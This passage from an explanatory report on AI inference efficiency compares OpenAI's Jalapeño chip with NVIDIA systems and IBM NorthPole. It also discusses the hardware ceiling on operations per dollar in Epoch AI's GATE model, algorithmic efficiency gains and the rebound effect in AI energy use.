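| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 40 | 16,000 | 0.06 |

(This assumes that the arithmetic keeps up and the power stays constant.)

With 400 users, the chip produces 81 times as many tokens per joule as with one, but each user waits five times as long. Operators choose how many users to serve at once. Someone reading a chatbot's answer may not notice the slower speed, but an AI agent that has to finish each step before starting the next will take five times as long to complete its task.

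### Jalapeño and the current trade-off

OpenAI presented measurements of this trade-off for its first inference chip, Jalapeño, at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems on three openly available language models. Each prompt had about 8,000 tokens and each answer about 1,000. The throughput figures appear to include both prompt and answer tokens.

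| Model | NVIDIA system | Best throughput per kW, Jalapeño vs NVIDIA (tokens/s) | Fastest speed per user, Jalapeño vs NVIDIA (tokens/s) | Throughput per kW at NVIDIA's fastest speed, Jalapeño vs NVIDIA (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 vs 44,960 | 1,459 vs 535 | 22,935 vs 427 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 vs 11,781 | 700 vs 169 | 12,258 vs 118 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 vs 11,862 | 694 vs 182 | 6,744 vs 120 |

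At its most efficient setting, Jalapeño delivers 1.5 to 1.9 times as much throughput per kilowatt as NVIDIA's systems. This advantage equals one or two years of efficiency gains at the recent rate.

Going from the most efficient setting to the fastest cuts the throughput per kilowatt of NVIDIA's systems about 100-fold. At that same speed per user, Jalapeño keeps 27% to 62% of its best throughput. OpenAI can therefore report leads of 54- to 104-fold at that speed, but those ratios compare Jalapeño with NVIDIA's systems at their least efficient setting. For bulk work, the relevant lead is 1.5- to 1.9-fold.

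The comparison uses each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. OpenAI measured at most 550 watts on Jalapeño in these tests, so Jalapeño would look more efficient if its measured power were used. But NVIDIA's chips may also draw less than their ratings, as the B200 did on ResNet-50. The figures exclude power for cooling and the rest of the server. The GB300 is still faster per chip in bulk work, by 20% on DeepSeek R1 and 30% on Kimi K2.5, so a company short of chips rather than power might prefer it.

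SemiAnalysis, the research firm that runs the benchmark, saw some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) note in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and that the firm's more realistic test of long, multi-step tasks is still to come. In SemiAnalysis's chart, NVIDIA's systems had the advantage of predicting several tokens at once, a shortcut that OpenAI's Jalapeño chip didn't use.

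Shan and colleagues also consider NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin a fairer comparison for Jalapeño, since it uses the same generation of memory and is already reaching customers. They credit it with 5.4 times the GB200's performance per megawatt. That would put it well ahead of Jalapeño if it applied to bulk work, but the ratio depends heavily on speed per user. Jon Peddie Research finds that Jalapeño still beats Vera Rubin's published results from July, though OpenAI didn't test the two side by side. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*, large-scale production won't begin until 2027.

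IBM's NorthPole keeps all of a model's weights in on-chip memory. A server with 16 of the chips generated 28,356 tokens per second with a 3-billion-weight language model while the chips drew 672 watts, which works out to 24 millijoules per token. Even without off-chip reads, text generation got only about 0.25 trillion operations per joule, counting two operations per weight for each token, compared with about 4.5 trillion when NorthPole runs ResNet-50.

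NorthPole's approach also becomes impractical for the largest models. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion weights, which occupy 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Each NorthPole chip holds 192 megabytes, so storing the weights would take about 2,600 chips. Jalapeño instead uses high-bandwidth memory and is designed to keep data close to where the chip uses it.

### A ceiling on operations per dollar

Hardware limits matter more in forecasts that span decades. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which investment in chips and research produces more compute, compute automates work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Without a limit on hardware, this loop could keep making computing cheaper indefinitely.

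GATE lets users set a minimum energy per operation, which it converts into a maximum number of operations per dollar, because the electricity to run a chip would cost money even if the chip were free.

Colossus provides a rough estimate of the limit on operations per dollar. Over four years at full speed, it could perform 2.5 × 10²⁸ operations for about $8.6 billion in hardware and electricity, or 2.9 × 10¹⁸ per dollar. If it were 200 times as energy-efficient, the electricity would cost only $8 million. If the hardware were also free, a dollar would buy 3.2 × 10²¹ operations, about 1,100 times as many as now. At the recent rate of growth in performance per dollar, reaching that limit would take 17 or 18 years.

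The ceiling therefore has almost no effect on a forecast for 2030, but it could largely determine a forecast for 2050. Actual compute per dollar would level off below the ceiling because chips also cost money. Power could also become more expensive as demand grows. GATE includes limits on energy supply and the warming effect of heat from computers, both of which could slow growth before hardware reaches its maximum efficiency.

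### Better algorithms and smaller models

Better algorithms get more from each operation, so AI can keep improving even if the number of operations reaches a ceiling. GATE accounts for this by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". The model treats algorithmic progress as a single number, although some improvements may work better at one scale than another.

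Recent progress of this kind has been faster than progress in chips. According to Epoch AI, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though competition may account for part of that fall. Hardware that became 1.4 times more efficient each year would have reduced energy use by only about half over the same period.

The investor Tunguz reports a similar pattern for models small enough to run on a user's own computer. Their performance per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

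These algorithmic gains are a strong reason not to treat compute as a measure of capability. If hardware stopped improving tomorrow, AI would still get better and cheaper for some time. The gains are weaker evidence that demand for compute will fall, because companies have used better algorithms and more compute together. The compute used to train frontier models has kept growing fivefold per year.

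### Do efficiency gains save energy?

Total energy use is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks. If energy per task halves and people respond by running three times as many tasks, total use rises by half, which economists call a rebound effect.

The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold per year, yet electricity use at AI data centres grew 50% in 2025. If all that electricity had gone to tasks of the same kind, the number of tasks would have risen at least 15-fold, but the major providers reported only three times as many active users.

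Harder tasks probably explain much of the difference. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh per year, under 1% of the energy data centres use. Video generation, long reasoning and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text query. Cheaper computing helped make these uses affordable.

The figures don't prove that efficiency caused the growth, since better models and heavy investment would have raised demand anyway. Without the efficiency gains, each task would have needed more energy. But a company short of power has little reason to use less of it when its chips improve. OpenAI expects Jalapeño to help it serve more demand from the same power, and Ostrovsky finds that larger models and growing demand have so far outweighed the savings.

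Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, explains that digital services once grew much faster than their electricity use because companies moved work from inefficient private server rooms to large cloud data centres. AI companies already use such data centres, so they can't save energy the same way. Total energy use could still fall if demand for AI levelled off while chips and models kept improving. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, warn that many assessments of AI's effects lack rigour, and that its wider effects on the economy and the energy system are deeply uncertain.
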